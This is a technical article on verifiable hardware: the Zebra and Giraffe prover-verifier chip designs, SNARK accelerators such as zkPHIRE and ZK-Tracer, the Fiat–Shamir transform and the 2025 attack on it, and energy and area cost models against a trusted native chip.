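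The third problem was the number of different operations. Zebra can use the same adders and multipliers throughout, while GGPR also needs Fourier transforms and cryptographic operations. These move data in very different ways, so it was difficult to use one circuit for several of them. The designers hadn't yet dealt with other issues, such as how the chip would handle the tens of millions of field elements that a GGPR prover needs as a fixed reference. They didn't think these problems ruled out an efficient SNARK chip, and hoped someone would design one.

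### SNARK accelerators since 2024

Siddharth Garg, one of Zebra's designers, has since worked on three such chips with colleagues at New York University. SZKP (2024) is for proofs based on the NTT. Its successors, zkSpeed and zkPHIRE (both 2025), are for HyperPlonk, a newer SNARK based on sum-check. The main source on the last two is *zkPHIRE* (Daftardar, Mo and colleagues, 2025).

One change is in the proofs themselves. In HyperPlonk, much of the prover's work is the same regular halving of tables as in Zebra and Giraffe. But the prover must also commit to its values by computing long sums k₁P₁ + k₂P₂ + ..., where each k is a number and each P is a point on an elliptic curve. These sums, called multi-scalar multiplications, take up most of the running time. The chip therefore still needs several kinds of circuit, which had troubled Zebra's team. Its designers deal with this mostly by using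 a lot of area. One version of zkPHIRE has six main modules on 294 mm², with up to 19 terabytes of data per second moving between them.

zkSpeed's sum-check circuit is built for a few particular equations. This became a limitation because newer proof systems allow custom gates, which do more work per gate than a single addition or multiplication. A custom gate might compute the fifth power of a number, for example. In HyperPlonk's benchmarks, such gates reduced the size of circuits by up to 32 times, but each gate's equation is longer and has a higher degree.

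zkPHIRE's circuit is programmable. It goes through an equation one term at a time and keeps sections of the tables in 16 small buffers, so that a table that appears in several terms doesn't have to be fetched again. If a term has more factors than the circuit can multiply at once, a scheduler splits it into steps. Daftardar and colleagues included the equation from Zebra's gates among their tests. They point out that a programmable unit could also be useful for verifiable ASICs, which have so far used fixed ones.

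With a memory bandwidth of one terabyte per second, zkPHIRE's sum-check unit achieved speed-ups approaching 1,000 times over a processor running four threads on a similar chip area. On average, about half of the unit's circuitry was in use. For complete proofs, the full zkPHIRE design was on average 1,486 times as fast as a 32-core processor and 11.87 times as fast as zkSpeed on the same area.

zkPHIRE's gain over zkSpeed on complete proofs is a poor measure of its sum-check circuits, because the gain probably comes mostly from the custom gates and a better use of area. On the equations that zkSpeed was designed for, zkPHIRE's sum-check unit was about 30% slower than an improved version of zkSpeed's, at roughly equal area and the same bandwidth. zkSpeed has nearly 300 megabytes of storage on the chip, and its storage needs make it impractical beyond about 17 million gates. zkPHIRE stores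 most of its data off the chip and uses the space for arithmetic.

ZK-Tracer, the 2026 design by Cui and colleagues, speeds up the step before the proof, in which a zkVM runs the program and records its execution. If this step takes 25% of the total time, speeding up the prover alone can make the whole process at most four times faster. ZK-Tracer runs the program on a small RISC-V processor, where an added circuit copies the values as they pass through, without slowing the program down. Other circuits then calculate the numbers that link the tables of the record.

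That calculation requires many divisions, which are slow in a finite field, so ZK-Tracer does them in batches. For instance, to find 1/a and 1/b, it computes ab, inverts the product, and multiplies the result by b to get 1/a and by a to get 1/b. A batch of N numbers needs one inversion and about 3(N − 1) multiplications.

Cui and colleagues compared ZK-Tracer with a 64-core server running the zkVM SP1. Across eight programs, ZK-Tracer produced the record between 1,413 and 2,362 times as fast as the server, with an average of 1,829. Their abstract gives this average as a maximum. They also project a 963-fold speed-up for the entire process if ZK-Tracer is combined with zkSpeed. This figure is much less reliable because the two designs aren't compatible as they stand. ZK-Tracer converts its values to a field of about 31 bits, as SP1 requires, while zkSpeed uses 255-bit numbers and a different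 proof system.

### Sum-check against the number theoretic transform

The designer of a SNARK chip has to choose between proofs based on sum-check and proofs based on the NTT. For a table of N entries, sum-check takes a number of operations proportional to N, and the NTT takes a number proportional to N log N. But many hardware designers preferred the NTT, because a chip can load data once and use it for many rounds of butterflies. In sum-check, each round has to go through all the tables before the next can start.

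In June 2026, Mo, Garg and colleagues compared NTT-based and sum-check provers on the same task, with the same on-chip memory and bandwidth. The task was to prove that a polynomial f is zero at each of N points. Many SNARKs use this form to express the claim that every gate is correct. Typically f is a combination such as g₁g₂ + g₃, where each g stands for a table of N values. A certain simple polynomial divides f exactly when f is zero at all N points, so the NTT-based prover calculates the quotient. The sum-check prover multiplies each value of f by a random weight and proves that the total is zero.

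Neither was always better. The results depended on how much of the data fitted on the chip:

- **Everything fits** (N = 2¹⁷, about 131,000). Sum-check was faster on small chips. On large ones, the NTT was faster for simple equations, because each of its rounds is shorter.
- **One table fits** (N = 2²⁰, about a million). The NTT can finish with one table before it loads the next, but sum-check needs parts of every table in every round. The NTT won when a simple equation involved many different tables, and sum-check won when there were few.
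- **Not even one table fits** (N = 2³², about 4 billion). The NTT has to be split into smaller transforms, so all the data must move to and from the chip twice. Sum-check was consistently faster.

Sum-check also did better when the equation multiplied many tables together. Going from g₁g₂ to g₁g₂g₃ doubles the length of the transforms, while a sum-check prover calculates only one more value per round, mostly with additions.

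These results are useful to SNARK chip designers, but they don't change the choice of protocol for a prover like Zebra's. Zebra's layers are mostly smaller than any table in the comparison, and its gates have simple equations. An NTT-based proof would also require the prover to commit to its polynomials, work that the comparison left out.

Multipliers for the large fields used in SNARKs also take up a lot of chip area. Mo and colleagues' 255-bit multiplier needs 0.073 mm² at 7 nm, slightly more than the 0.069 mm² that Zebra's multiplier for the 61-bit prime needs at 45 nm. The comparison is rough because the designs aim for different speeds, but larger multipliers could clearly use up much of the area that a SNARK chip saves by being made in a modern factory.

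### Proving software and proving the chip's own work

The SNARK accelerators are meant to speed up proofs about software. zkPHIRE receives tables of values from a computation that has already run elsewhere and produces a proof about them. Zebra's sub-provers, by contrast, calculate the result and prove it in the same circuits.

A buyer still wouldn't have to trust the accelerator, because the verifier should reject a wrong result even if a Trojan corrupts the accelerator or the processor that produced the tables. A principal could therefore combine an untrusted processor and accelerator with a trusted verifier to get a system that can run many different programs. ZK-Tracer with a suitable prover would come close to such a system.

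However, the published speed-ups don't show whether such a system would be worth building, because they compare an accelerator with a software prover rather than with running the computation natively. If a software prover takes a million times as long as the computation, a prover that is 1,486 times faster still takes about 670 times as long as the computation. The accelerator's energy use and chip area also matter, as does any work the verifier must do.

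Some of that effort goes into features that a verifiable ASIC doesn't need. HyperPlonk's proofs are only 4 to 5 kilobytes long, hide the prover's data and can be checked by anyone. These features are valuable on a blockchain, where thousands of computers might check the same proof. A verifiable ASIC has only one verifier, which sits next to the prover and already has the input.

### What has been made in silicon

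The results for these designs come from synthesis, simulation and models, not from measurements of finished chips. In synthesis, software translates a design into the logic gates of a particular manufacturing process and estimates its area, speed and power. A cycle-accurate simulation then reproduces what the circuit would do at each tick of its clock.

| Design | Basis of the results | Technology node |
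|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Synthesis of arithmetic circuits and small sub-provers, simulation, and a cost model for larger sizes | 45 nm for the prover, extrapolated to 7 nm |
| Giraffe | Simulation and a cost model | Zebra's figures for arithmetic circuits |
| zkPHIRE | Synthesis of the main components, simulation and models | 22 nm, scaled to 7 nm |
| ZK-Tracer | Synthesis of the accelerator and simulation | 28 nm |
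| Sum-check and NTT designs of Mo and colleagues | Synthesis of the main components, simulation and models | 22 nm, scaled to 7 nm |

Daftardar and colleagues say their simulation method is similar to the one used for SZKP and zkSpeed. Cui and colleagues based ZK-Tracer on SCR1, an open-source processor core that others had already tested in silicon, but their additions exist only as a synthesised design.

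Zebra's designers checked their model on small circuits. For sub-provers of 16 to 128 gates, the model overestimated the area by 8 to 11%, came within 1% of the simulated delay and predicted the number of additions and multiplications exactly. The designers simulated provers and verifiers for NTTs of up to 64 points and used the model for anything larger, because synthesising and simulating even a medium-sized chip can take thousands of hours of processor time.

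It is unclear whether the team ever made the silicon prototype that Garg announced through NYU Tandon in 2016. The Giraffe paper, published a year later, relied on simulation and modelling, as did zkPHIRE and the 2026 comparison, both of which Garg co-authored. A prototype would have tested several of the designers' assumptions. For instance, when Wahby and colleagues estimated the area and energy of the protocol's calculations in the Giraffe paper, they counted only the arithmetic circuits. They expected the control circuits to add very little, but left confirming this to future work.

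Sum-check on its own has been measured on real graphics processors. In *zkDuel*, Narang, Daftardar and Reagen (2026) ran it on 25 equations based on zkPHIRE's, using Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and numbers of 32 to 256 bits. These chips have no built-in circuit for multiplying 256-bit numbers, so each such multiplication takes 64 small multiplications and additions, plus carrying digits and reducing the result modulo the prime. One improvement replaced multiplications with additions where a round needs values at t = 2, 3 and so on, since each value differs from the last by the same amount. This made the 256-bit calculations 1.55 to 1.75 times as fast.

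Narang and colleagues also found that on the H100, programs in Triton, a language based on Python, were typically only 1.4 times slower than programs in Nvidia's lower-level CUDA at 256 bits, but 3.5 times slower at 32 bits. They consider ease of programming important because the equations in proof systems change faster than programmers can rewrite code by hand. These changes are an even bigger problem for a chip with fixed proof circuits.

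## Building and supplying the verifier

The verifier can be a chip from an older trusted foundry, or software on a trusted processor. Zebra's designers wrote both versions, adapting the software from Allspice, an earlier proof system in the same family. Software is easier to develop and change, but an old processor may be too slow to run it. For a circuit with 20 layers of 16,384 gates, the verifier needs about 100,000 field multiplications per run. At 10,000 runs a second, it needs about a billion multiplications a second, probably too many for any processor made before Trojans became a concern. The resource requirements that Wahby and colleagues report for Zebra are for a verifier chip.

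### A small chip with uneven work

The verifier does most of its work at the start and end of the proof, where it evaluates the extensions of the output and the input. For the 20-layer circuit, these two tasks take about 98,000 multiplications. The steps in between take about 2,000, or roughly 100 per layer.

Zebra's verifier evaluates the output of one run and the input of an earlier run at the same time, while a small shared circuit processes the inner layers one after another. Sharing this circuit saves area without slowing the verifier down, because the input and output evaluations limit its speed. If each layer had its own circuit, as in the prover, most of them would sit idle. In the designers' model of a 1,024-point NTT, 12 multipliers handle the input and output, and four handle the rest. These 16 multipliers and their adders take up 51 mm² at 350 nm, while the prover's roughly 7,000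 multipliers fit into 22 mm² at 7 nm.

Giraffe's verifier evaluates the extensions with about a third as many multiplications as Zebra's. An extension's value is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by a weight that depends on its label. In a table of 16,384 entries, the labels have 14 bits, and each weight is the product of one factor for the first seven bits and another for the last seven. Each half has only 128 possible factors. The verifier calculates the factors for one half once and uses them to reduce each of 128 groups of entries to a single number. It then combines the 128 results using the factors for the other half. This takes about 16,900 multiplications, compared with 49,000 for Zebra's method.

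The verifier's procedure depends on the prover's circuit only through the wiring values that someone computes for the verifier, so one verifier design can serve many computations. Wahby and colleagues think a slightly modified chip could even accept the number of layers, gates, inputs and outputs as settings. Reusing a design saves money, because a trusted chip design with no defects is expensive and the native baseline needs a new one for every computation. But the verifier enforces whatever circuit its wiring values describe, so the principal has to trust whoever calculates them.

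### Connecting the two chips

In each run of the 20-layer circuit, the verifier sends the prover 16,384 inputs and nearly 600 challenges. The prover returns 16,384 outputs and about 2,000 numbers for the proof. Traffic in both directions totals more than 2 megabits per run, or over 20 gigabits a second at 10,000 runs a second. The prover must also wait for a challenge about 580 times in each run, although it can work on other runs in the meantime.

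Zebra's designers connected its two chips with 3D packaging, which stacks them in one package and makes the connections very short. They rejected the usual method, mounting the chips on a circuit board, because the board's wiring would limit bandwidth and use too much energy. In their model of the 1,024-point NTT, the 3D link accounts for only about 0.1% of the system's energy.

The integrator would need access to chip-stacking technology, since stacking is a trusted step. Wahby and colleagues thought that was realistic. Stacking requires much less precision than making even old-generation transistors, and some high-security products already used it in 2016. A principal who runs the verifier as software on an existing processor probably can't stack the chips, and would have to accept a slower link or fewer runs per second.

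### Delivering challenges on hard drives

For each run, Zebra's verifier needs prepared data that match its random challenges. In the three-gate example, the challenges in the first two rounds were 10 and 4, so the wiring value was (1 − 10) × 4 = −36. The verifier could calculate this itself, but for a large circuit the calculation takes 12 to 15 operations per gate, which is more work than running the circuit. The integrator therefore does it in advance on trusted computers.

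The data for one run of the 20-layer circuit consist of 321 numbers. Each layer has two wiring values and 14 coefficients that help the verifier evaluate the polynomial on the line between two points. The last number is a random seed from which the verifier regenerates most of its challenges. Storing the seed instead of those challenges cuts the data by about two-thirds.

The integrator delivers the data to the operator on hard drives. Wahby and colleagues give the example of 10,000 runs a second, each using 10,000 bytes. That adds up to 8.6 terabytes a day, so a 10-terabyte drive lasts a little over 24 hours. The 20-layer circuit needs about 2,600 bytes per run, so the same drive would last four and a half days.

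The data must stay secret, because a prover that has its challenges in advance can forge a proof. The wiring values would help the prover even without the seed. In the three-gate example, revealing that the value is −36 reduces the possible pairs of challenges from 9,409 to 96.

A drive as trustworthy as the verifier would be very expensive, so Zebra uses an ordinary one and encrypts the data. The verifier and the integrator share a key, which the verifier keeps in a small memory on its own chip. The encryption also lets the verifier detect altered data, in which case it rejects the run. A builder should also number the records and have the verifier refuse any number it has already used. Otherwise someone could copy an old record back onto the drive, and the prover would already know its challenges.

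The integrator gives the same records to many verifiers to spread out the work of preparing them. If preparing a record takes 15 times as much work as running the circuit, and 3,000 verifiers use it, each verifier's share is 0.5% of the work of running the circuit. Each verifier has its own isolated prover, so no prover should learn what another has seen.

A prover could still signal its challenges to others by deliberately getting proofs rejected in a pattern. After any rejection, the operator must therefore stop using every record that the rejecting verifier has seen, throughout the deployment. Suppose two verifiers use the same records, at 10,000 runs a second and 10,000 bytes per run, and the first is an hour ahead. If the first rejects a run, the second has to skip 360 gigabytes of records. This signaling would be slow and the failures visible, but Wahby and colleagues warn that cheating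 chips could hide it among ordinary hardware faults if the operator expects some.

Other systems share the preparation differently, as Walfish showed in the 2016 talk on Zebra. Pinocchio can reuse it for every future run of the same computation, while Allspice uses the same challenges for a whole batch of runs. Batching would be awkward in Zebra because the prover would have to store every gate's value for the whole batch before it received the first challenge. For 1,000 runs of the 20-layer circuit, those values would take up about 2.5 gigabytes.

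A year after Zebra, several of its designers called the daily deliveries a "preposterous assumption" in the Giraffe paper. To fill each day's drive for a 20-layer circuit that runs 10,000 times a second, the integrator's trusted computers would have to do 40 to 50 billion operations a second, day and night. If a few thousand verifiers were in separate places, each would also need its own copy of every drive.

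### Doing the preparation during the run

Giraffe's verifier needs no deliveries because it picks its own challenges and calculates the wiring values while the proof is in progress. This is practical because Giraffe checks identical copies of a circuit at once, and one set of wiring values covers them all. Wahby and colleagues still call this calculation precomputation because it doesn't depend on the input.

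If the 327,680 gates of the 20-layer circuit form 64 copies of a smaller circuit with 20 layers of 256 gates, computing the wiring values would take 15 operations for each of the smaller circuit's 5,120 gates. That is 76,800 operations, less than a quarter of the work of running all 64 copies. With only ten copies, computing the wiring values would take more work than running the circuits.

Giraffe's verifier also doesn't need the 14 prepared coefficients per layer. Giraffe's prover describes the polynomial on the line by its coefficients instead of its values at several points, so the verifier needs only about one multiplication for each coefficient. The prover does extra work to find these coefficients, but its operations use much less energy than the verifier's.

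Each verifier draws fresh challenges for every run, so a rejection reveals nothing that another verifier will use later. But the verifier needs a trustworthy source of random numbers, because a weakened generator like the one Becker and colleagues designed would let a prover guess the challenges.

Giraffe's verifier does more work than Zebra's, and the operator needs either enough inputs to fill the copies or a program that the compiler can split into identical chunks. If the operator has one of these, Giraffe is a much more realistic design than Zebra.

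### Replacing the questions with a hash

Zebra and Giraffe convince only the verifier that issues the challenges. A recording of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, because a prover that knew the challenges in advance could have faked one for a false output. If a customer, regulator or court needs to check the result later, the prover has to produce a proof that they can check without having taken part in the exchange.

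The standard way to do this is the Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in 1986 for digital signatures. The prover computes each challenge as a hash of what it has sent so far, and sends the whole proof in one message. The verifier recomputes the hashes and makes the usual checks, which anyone can do because the challenges are no longer secret. According to *zkComposer* (2026), the method is standard in proofs about machine-learning models, where back-and-forth communication is usually impractical.

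The hash must include the statement being proved as well as the prover's messages. Suppose the true output is (5, 7), whose extension is 5(1 − X) + 7X. If the hash leaves out the output, the prover can compute the first challenge before choosing which output to claim. For a challenge of 10, the extension's value is −45 + 70 = 25. The wrong output (15, 16) also gives −135 + 160 = 25, so the prover can claim it without the verifier noticing. Programmers have made this kind of mistake in real systems. The prototype in *VRMaaS* (2026), a system for checking the reward models used to train language models, hashes the full public statement, all commitments and every earlier message before drawing a challenge.

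Even with a correct hash, a dishonest prover can now make many attempts in private. In the one-round example modulo 97, a false quadratic passes for two of the 97 possible challenges. An interactive prover gets one attempt, and the verifier sees if it fails, but a prover that computes the challenge itself can keep trying false quadratics until one passes, which should take about 49 attempts.

With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 and the 20-layer circuit, the easiest step to attack is the merging of two claims, where a false polynomial can agree with the true one at up to 14 points. A forgery takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ attempts, which a thousand machines, each trying a billion hashes a second, would finish in about two days. The foundry could do this before it made the chip and store the false proof in a Trojan triggered by one input. Drawing the challenges from a much larger field makes the search infeasible.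 The verifier could also send a fresh random number with each input and require the prover to include it in every hash, so that the foundry couldn't prepare proofs in advance.

Generating the challenges with a hash also rules out Zebra's method of storing precomputed wiring values on hard drives, because the challenges then depend on the input and output. The verifier would have to calculate those values during the run, as Giraffe's does, and the prover would need extra circuits for hashing.

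### A circuit that predicts its own challenge

The usual argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash function's outputs as completely random. Researchers had known for decades that this argument can fail for a real hash function, but their examples were protocols designed to fail. In January 2025, *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov) showed that the argument also fails for a standard type of proof based on GKR.

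The attack applies to systems in which the circuit has a hidden input. The prover commits to this input, and claims that some hidden input makes the circuit produce a certain output. The verifier identifies the circuit by a short digest, usually a hash of its description. Khovratovich and colleagues constructed a circuit that does the following with its hidden input w:

1. It computes the commitment to w.
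2. It hashes w, the commitment and the output (0, 0), and calls the result γ.
3. It outputs γ and γ − 1.

The two outputs always differ by one, so no hidden input can make them both zero. The prover nevertheless claims that both are zero, and uses the circuit's own digest as w. The circuit then hashes the same data that the verifier will hash to get its first challenge, so γ equals that challenge.

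If the hash is 10, for example, the true output is (10, 9). Its extension is 10 − X, which is zero at the challenge 10. The extension of the false output (0, 0) is zero everywhere, so the two extensions agree at the one point where the verifier compares them. The prover then has a true claim to prove and can follow the protocol honestly, so the verifier accepts the false output every time.

The circuit can compute a hash that includes the circuit's own digest because it receives the digest as the hidden input. The digest therefore doesn't have to be built into the circuit, where adding it would change the digest. The attack works for any hash function, provided the proof system allows circuits deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment.

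A second version is more worrying for anyone who accepts circuits from other people. Khovratovich and colleagues can turn nearly any circuit into one that computes the same function but lets them prove one false output of their choice. Testing wouldn't reveal the change, because the altered circuit still gives the right outputs. The researchers also sketched attacks on circuits that run whatever program the hidden input contains, so searching a circuit for a copy of the hash function isn't a complete defence.

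Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* called the result exciting in theory but highly contrived, and did not expect it to lead to practical attacks. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that circuits containing these hash functions are common, because many systems prove that they have checked another proof. They add that the attack doesn't seem to apply to very simple circuits with a standard form. The risk is therefore small for a principal who writes a plain circuit for an NTT, but serious for a service that proves circuits from strangers.

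Neither Zebra nor Giraffe is vulnerable as designed. Their challenges come from the verifier's random numbers, which no circuit can compute.

### Repairs since the attack

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested making the hash function too deep for the circuits the system accepts to compute. A designer can apply the hash repeatedly, or make the circuits shallower by having the prover commit to some intermediate values. Polyhedra, the company behind the GKR-based prover Expander, introduced similar countermeasures after the researchers told it about the attack. Nobody has proved that such measures are enough.

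Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, considered restrictions on circuits highly impractical, because real hash functions are simple and real circuits are large. They proposed adding a puzzle:

1. The prover hashes its messages to get a puzzle.
2. It solves the puzzle, which takes a long time.
3. It hashes the messages together with the solution to get the challenge.

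The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. But a circuit can't predict the challenge without solving the puzzle itself, and the puzzle must be too hard for a circuit of that size. Bitcoin's puzzles wouldn't be suitable because a lucky guess can solve them at once. Arnon and Yogev's puzzle is almost impossible to solve without doing the full work.

The puzzle-based method was proved secure in an idealised model, for protocols with three messages. GKR has far more messages, and the proof for such protocols was left to future work. The method would also suit a prover chip poorly, because the chip would have to spend longer solving the puzzle than running the whole circuit.

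The question was still open in late 2026. Kim's machine-checked analysis of GKR covers only the interactive protocol and leaves out Fiat–Shamir, citing the 2025 attack. Developers still use Fiat–Shamir, as in the *VRMaaS* prototype, and rely on careful hashing and the absence of a known attack on their particular circuits. In a verifiable ASIC, the verifier sits next to the prover and can easily send it challenges, so the interactive protocol is the better choice unless someone else has to check the proofs.

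### What to do after a rejection

The verifier must hold back each output until the proof is complete, because otherwise a system could act on a wrong output before the verifier rejects it. In Zebra's design for the 1,024-point NTT, 20 runs are in progress at once and one finishes every 20 microseconds, so each run takes about 400 microseconds.

An honest, working prover always passes, so a rejection means something has gone wrong. The cause might be a Trojan, a temporary hardware fault, an error on the link or a damaged record on the drive. The verifier can detect a damaged record because the decryption check fails, but one bad proof isn't enough to distinguish a Trojan from a hardware fault. A prover that stops responding produces no proof to check, so the verifier needs a time limit and should treat a timeout as a rejection.

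The safest response is to stop, if necessary with a kill switch. Stopping makes sense for a weapon or a signing key, where no output is better than a doubtful one. But it is a poor choice for a system that has to keep running, especially if an attacker can send the input that triggers the Trojan.

Retrying is reasonable when faults are common. The verifier must use new challenges, because the prover has seen the old ones. Allowing three attempts at the 20-layer circuit raises the chance of accepting a wrong output only from 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The second attempt will probably succeed if the fault was temporary, but will probably fail if the cause is a Trojan that responds to that input.

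If the retries fail, the system can run the computation on a trusted processor, which is slow but gives a correct result. If the prover normally handles 10,000 runs a second and the trusted processor can do 100, the processor can handle the failed runs as long as they make up no more than 1% of the total. A fallback fast enough to replace the prover completely would be the native baseline, the chip the principal was trying to avoid building.

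A server can sensibly retry once or twice, then use the fallback and count the failures. The operator should set a limit slightly above the normal fault rate and remove any prover that exceeds it from service. With Zebra, the operator also has to discard the records after every rejection, even one that a retry resolves, because a Trojan could make its failures look like ordinary faults.

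## Counting the cost and finding the break-even point

Zebra passes its cost test if its verifier and prover together cost less than the native baseline, a trusted chip at the verifier's technology node that runs the computation directly. Giraffe's designers set themselves a harder test:

cost of verifier + cost of prover + cost of precomputation < cost of native baseline.

In their 2017 talk on Giraffe, Wahby and colleagues conceded that Zebra fails this version.

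Wahby and colleagues acknowledge in the Zebra paper that Ben-Sasson and colleagues had already set the goal of counting both the prover's and the verifier's work in a 2013 theory paper. In that earlier construction, the total work falls below that of native execution only at problem sizes of around 2⁴³, or 9 trillion, which is more than any working system could handle.

A weak baseline can make almost any system look good. In some published results, verifying a proof was faster than multiplying two 110 × 110 matrices natively. When Wahby and colleagues ran the native multiplication on a similar processor with ordinary compiler settings, it took less than a millisecond, about a tenth of the reported time for checking the proof.

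### Two measures and two limits

The first measure is energy per run, a proxy for operating cost. The second is chip area divided by throughput, a proxy for the cost of manufacturing enough hardware for a given workload. Area alone would be misleading, because a designer can shrink a chip by using one multiplier for everything, which makes the chip very slow.

The prover and verifier come from different factories, so their areas can't simply be added. Zebra's designers use a weighted sum,

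Aₛ / T = (A_V + A_P / s) / T,

where A_V and A_P are the areas of the verifier and the prover, and T is the number of runs per second. With s = 10, a square millimetre of the advanced chip counts for a tenth of a square millimetre of the old one. With s = 1/3, it counts for three. The designers tried values from 1/3 to 10 and didn't choose between them, since the right value varies with the principal and prices are hard to compare across factories.

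The analysis also limits each chip to 200 mm², because larger chips have more defects, and the whole system to 150 watts, because of heat. For the verifier, the power limit is much tighter than the area limit. A field multiplier at 350 nm uses 220 nanojoules and takes 26 nanoseconds per multiplication, so one running continuously draws about 8.5 watts. About 17 of them reach the power limit, although more than 70 would fit on the chip.

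We can learn little from speed alone. In a 2016 talk on Zebra, Wahby and colleagues reported 10,000 to 100,000 proofs per second, while existing implementations needed at least ten seconds per proof. They added on the same slide that this wasn't a serious evaluation. The comparison is between a chip and software, and it leaves out the baseline.

### Where the figures come from

Zebra's designers synthesised an adder and a multiplier for the field of integers modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, using one library of standard cells for each of two technology nodes:

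| | Energy | Area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 350 nm | 3.1 nJ | 0.21 mm² | 6.2 ns |
| Multiplication, 350 nm | 220 nJ | 2.7 mm² | 26 ns |
| Addition, 45 nm | 0.006 nJ | 0.0065 mm² | 0.7 ns |
| Multiplication, 45 nm | 0.21 nJ | 0.069 mm² | 2.3 ns |

The figures for communication, storage and random numbers come from published measurements of real chips, such as stacked processors, memories, encryption chips and optical links. Models that the chip industry uses for planning scale these measurements to the required process nodes. A cost model then counts how many operations of each kind a run needs. Its counts agreed closely with cycle-accurate simulations of small circuits, as described earlier.

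The baseline is an estimate too, produced by a procedure that divides the chip's area between adders and multipliers according to the circuit's needs, then chooses how to pipeline the layers. Wahby and colleagues note that a designer could improve on this by hand for a particular circuit, so the baseline isn't the best possible trusted chip. For the number theoretic transform (NTT), however, they favored the baseline by not counting the work of obtaining the powers of ω.

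The main results for both Zebra and Giraffe use a trusted node of 350 nm and an untrusted node of 7 nm, which are about 20 years apart. Several figure captions in the two papers swap these values, but the slides by Wahby and colleagues confirm that the trusted node is the 350 nm one.

### One circuit in detail

The cost model is simple enough to work through by hand. The familiar circuit has 20 layers of 16,384 gates each, and half the gates multiply while half add. With G as the number of gates per layer, log G is 14 in base 2.

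The baseline evaluates each gate once. Its 163,840 multiplications use 220 nJ each, or 36.0 mJ, and the same number of additions use 3.1 nJ each, or 0.5 mJ. Receiving the inputs and sending the outputs adds about 0.1 mJ, for a total of 36.7 mJ.

In the model, the verifier performs 7 × 20 × 14 + 6 × 16,384 = 100,264 multiplications, which use 22.1 millijoules, and 15 × 20 × 14 + 2 × 16,384 = 36,968 additions, which use 0.1 millijoules. Everything else, including communication with the prover and reading the encrypted records, adds less than 0.2 millijoules. The total is 22.3 millijoules, so the verifier alone uses 14.4 millijoules less than the baseline.

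The prover has far more to do:

- 20 × 16,384 × 14² = 64.2 million multiplications
- 9 × 20 × 16,384 × 14 = 41.3 million additions
- 4 × 20 × 16,384 × 14 = 18.4 million further operations, half of each kind

The prover performs 73.4 million multiplications to prove a computation that contains 163,840 multiplications, or about 450 for each one. On a 45 nm chip, where each multiplication uses 0.21 nJ, they use 15.4 millijoules in total. Additions, storage and communication bring the prover's total to 15.8 millijoules.

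| | Energy per run |
|---|---|
| Native baseline, 350 nm | 36.7 mJ |
| Verifier, 350 nm | 22.3 mJ |
| Prover, 45 nm | 15.8 mJ |
| Verifier and 45 nm prover | 38.1 mJ |

With a 45 nm prover, the system therefore uses slightly more energy than the chip it is meant to replace. If energy scales with the cube of the feature size, moving to 7 nm divides the prover's energy by (45/7)³, or about 266, to 0.06 millijoules. The system then uses 22.4 millijoules in total, and the baseline uses 1.6 times as much.

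The cube rule probably overstates the energy saved by moving from 45 nm to 7 nm. Judging from the 7 nm figures that Wahby and colleagues give for the NTT, energy seems to fall by a factor of 50 to 100. The prover would then use 0.15 to 0.3 millijoules, which is still about 1% of the verifier's energy.

### What the saving depends on

Once the prover uses this little energy, the result depends almost entirely on how many multiplications the verifier avoids. A multiplication at 350 nm takes 71 times the energy of an addition, so additions hardly matter. For each gate of width, the baseline does ten multiplications, one in every second layer. The verifier does six to evaluate the extensions of the input and the output. With eight layers, the baseline would do four, and Zebra would use more energy than the baseline even if the prover used none.

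Width matters because the verifier also does some multiplications for each layer, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the width. A layer of 16,384 gates requires 98, and a layer of 64 still requires 42. With 20 layers of 64 gates, the verifier would do 1,224 multiplications in all, while the baseline would do 640. In a wide circuit, the per-layer work becomes negligible.

The calculation leaves out Zebra's precomputation, which takes 12 to 15 operations per gate. If most of those operations were multiplications, a 350 nm chip would need around a joule to do the precomputation for one run, more than 20 times the energy of the baseline. Dividing that among 3,000 verifiers brings it to about 0.3 millijoules each. Zebra's saving therefore depends on verifiers sharing the precomputation, which is delivered on drives.

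### Where Zebra breaks even

For the NTT, Zebra uses more energy than the baseline on small transforms and is roughly level with it at 1,024 points. On larger transforms it is better by a factor of two to three. Wahby and colleagues give detailed costs for three sizes, which add up as follows:

| Points | Verifier energy | Prover energy | Verifier area | Prover area | Time between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
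| 64 | 380 µJ | 0.7 µJ | 70 mm² | 3 mm² | 3.1 µs |
| 1,024 | 2,700 µJ | 16 µJ | 61 mm² | 24 mm² | 20 µs |
| 8,192 | 17,000 µJ | 220 µJ | 53 mm² | 197 mm² | 133 µs |

The verifier uses about 99% of the energy at every size and also limits the speed. Its chip has room for more multipliers in all three designs, but adding them would push the system over 150 watts.

For point multiplication on the elliptic curve Curve25519, Zebra breaks even at about 100 parallel multiplications and uses about half the baseline's energy at several hundred. The published energy figures are for a run of five steps, and a complete multiplication takes 51 runs. Multiplying by 51 gives 9.7 millijoules per point multiplication with 170 in parallel, and 6.6 with 1,147, the most that fit on the prover chip. The verifier reaches its area limit before its power limit because circuits for 255-bit numbers are so large.

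Wahby and colleagues concluded that Zebra needs a computation with tens of thousands of operations, including thousands of multiplications per layer, and a technology gap of more than a decade. They called this regime "narrow but distinct". They counted both chips and the traffic between them, so their claim of a real saving within that regime is fairly convincing, although it is still a claim about a model.

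### Giraffe pays for its preparation

Giraffe calculates its own wiring values during each run, so its energy figures include the work that Zebra leaves to the integrator. Wahby and colleagues found that Giraffe breaks even at about 30 parallel copies of a circuit. Their main example has 20 layers of 256 gates per copy, half of them multipliers.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer:

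1. Running one copy directly takes 2,560 multiplications and 2,560 additions, or 0.57 millijoules at 350 nm.
2. Giraffe's verifier needs about one multiplication for each input and each output. That is 512 per copy, or 0.11 millijoules.
3. Each copy therefore saves about 0.46 millijoules.
4. The wiring values take 12 to 15 operations for each of the 5,120 gates in one copy. If nearly all of these are multiplications, they use 14 to 17 millijoules, regardless of the number of copies.
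5. Dividing 14 to 17 by 0.46 gives 30 to 37 copies.

The break-even point depends little on the circuit's width, because a wider copy takes more preparation but also saves more. In the designers' model, the break-even point falls from about 40 copies at eight gates per layer to about 20 above 1,024 gates per layer.

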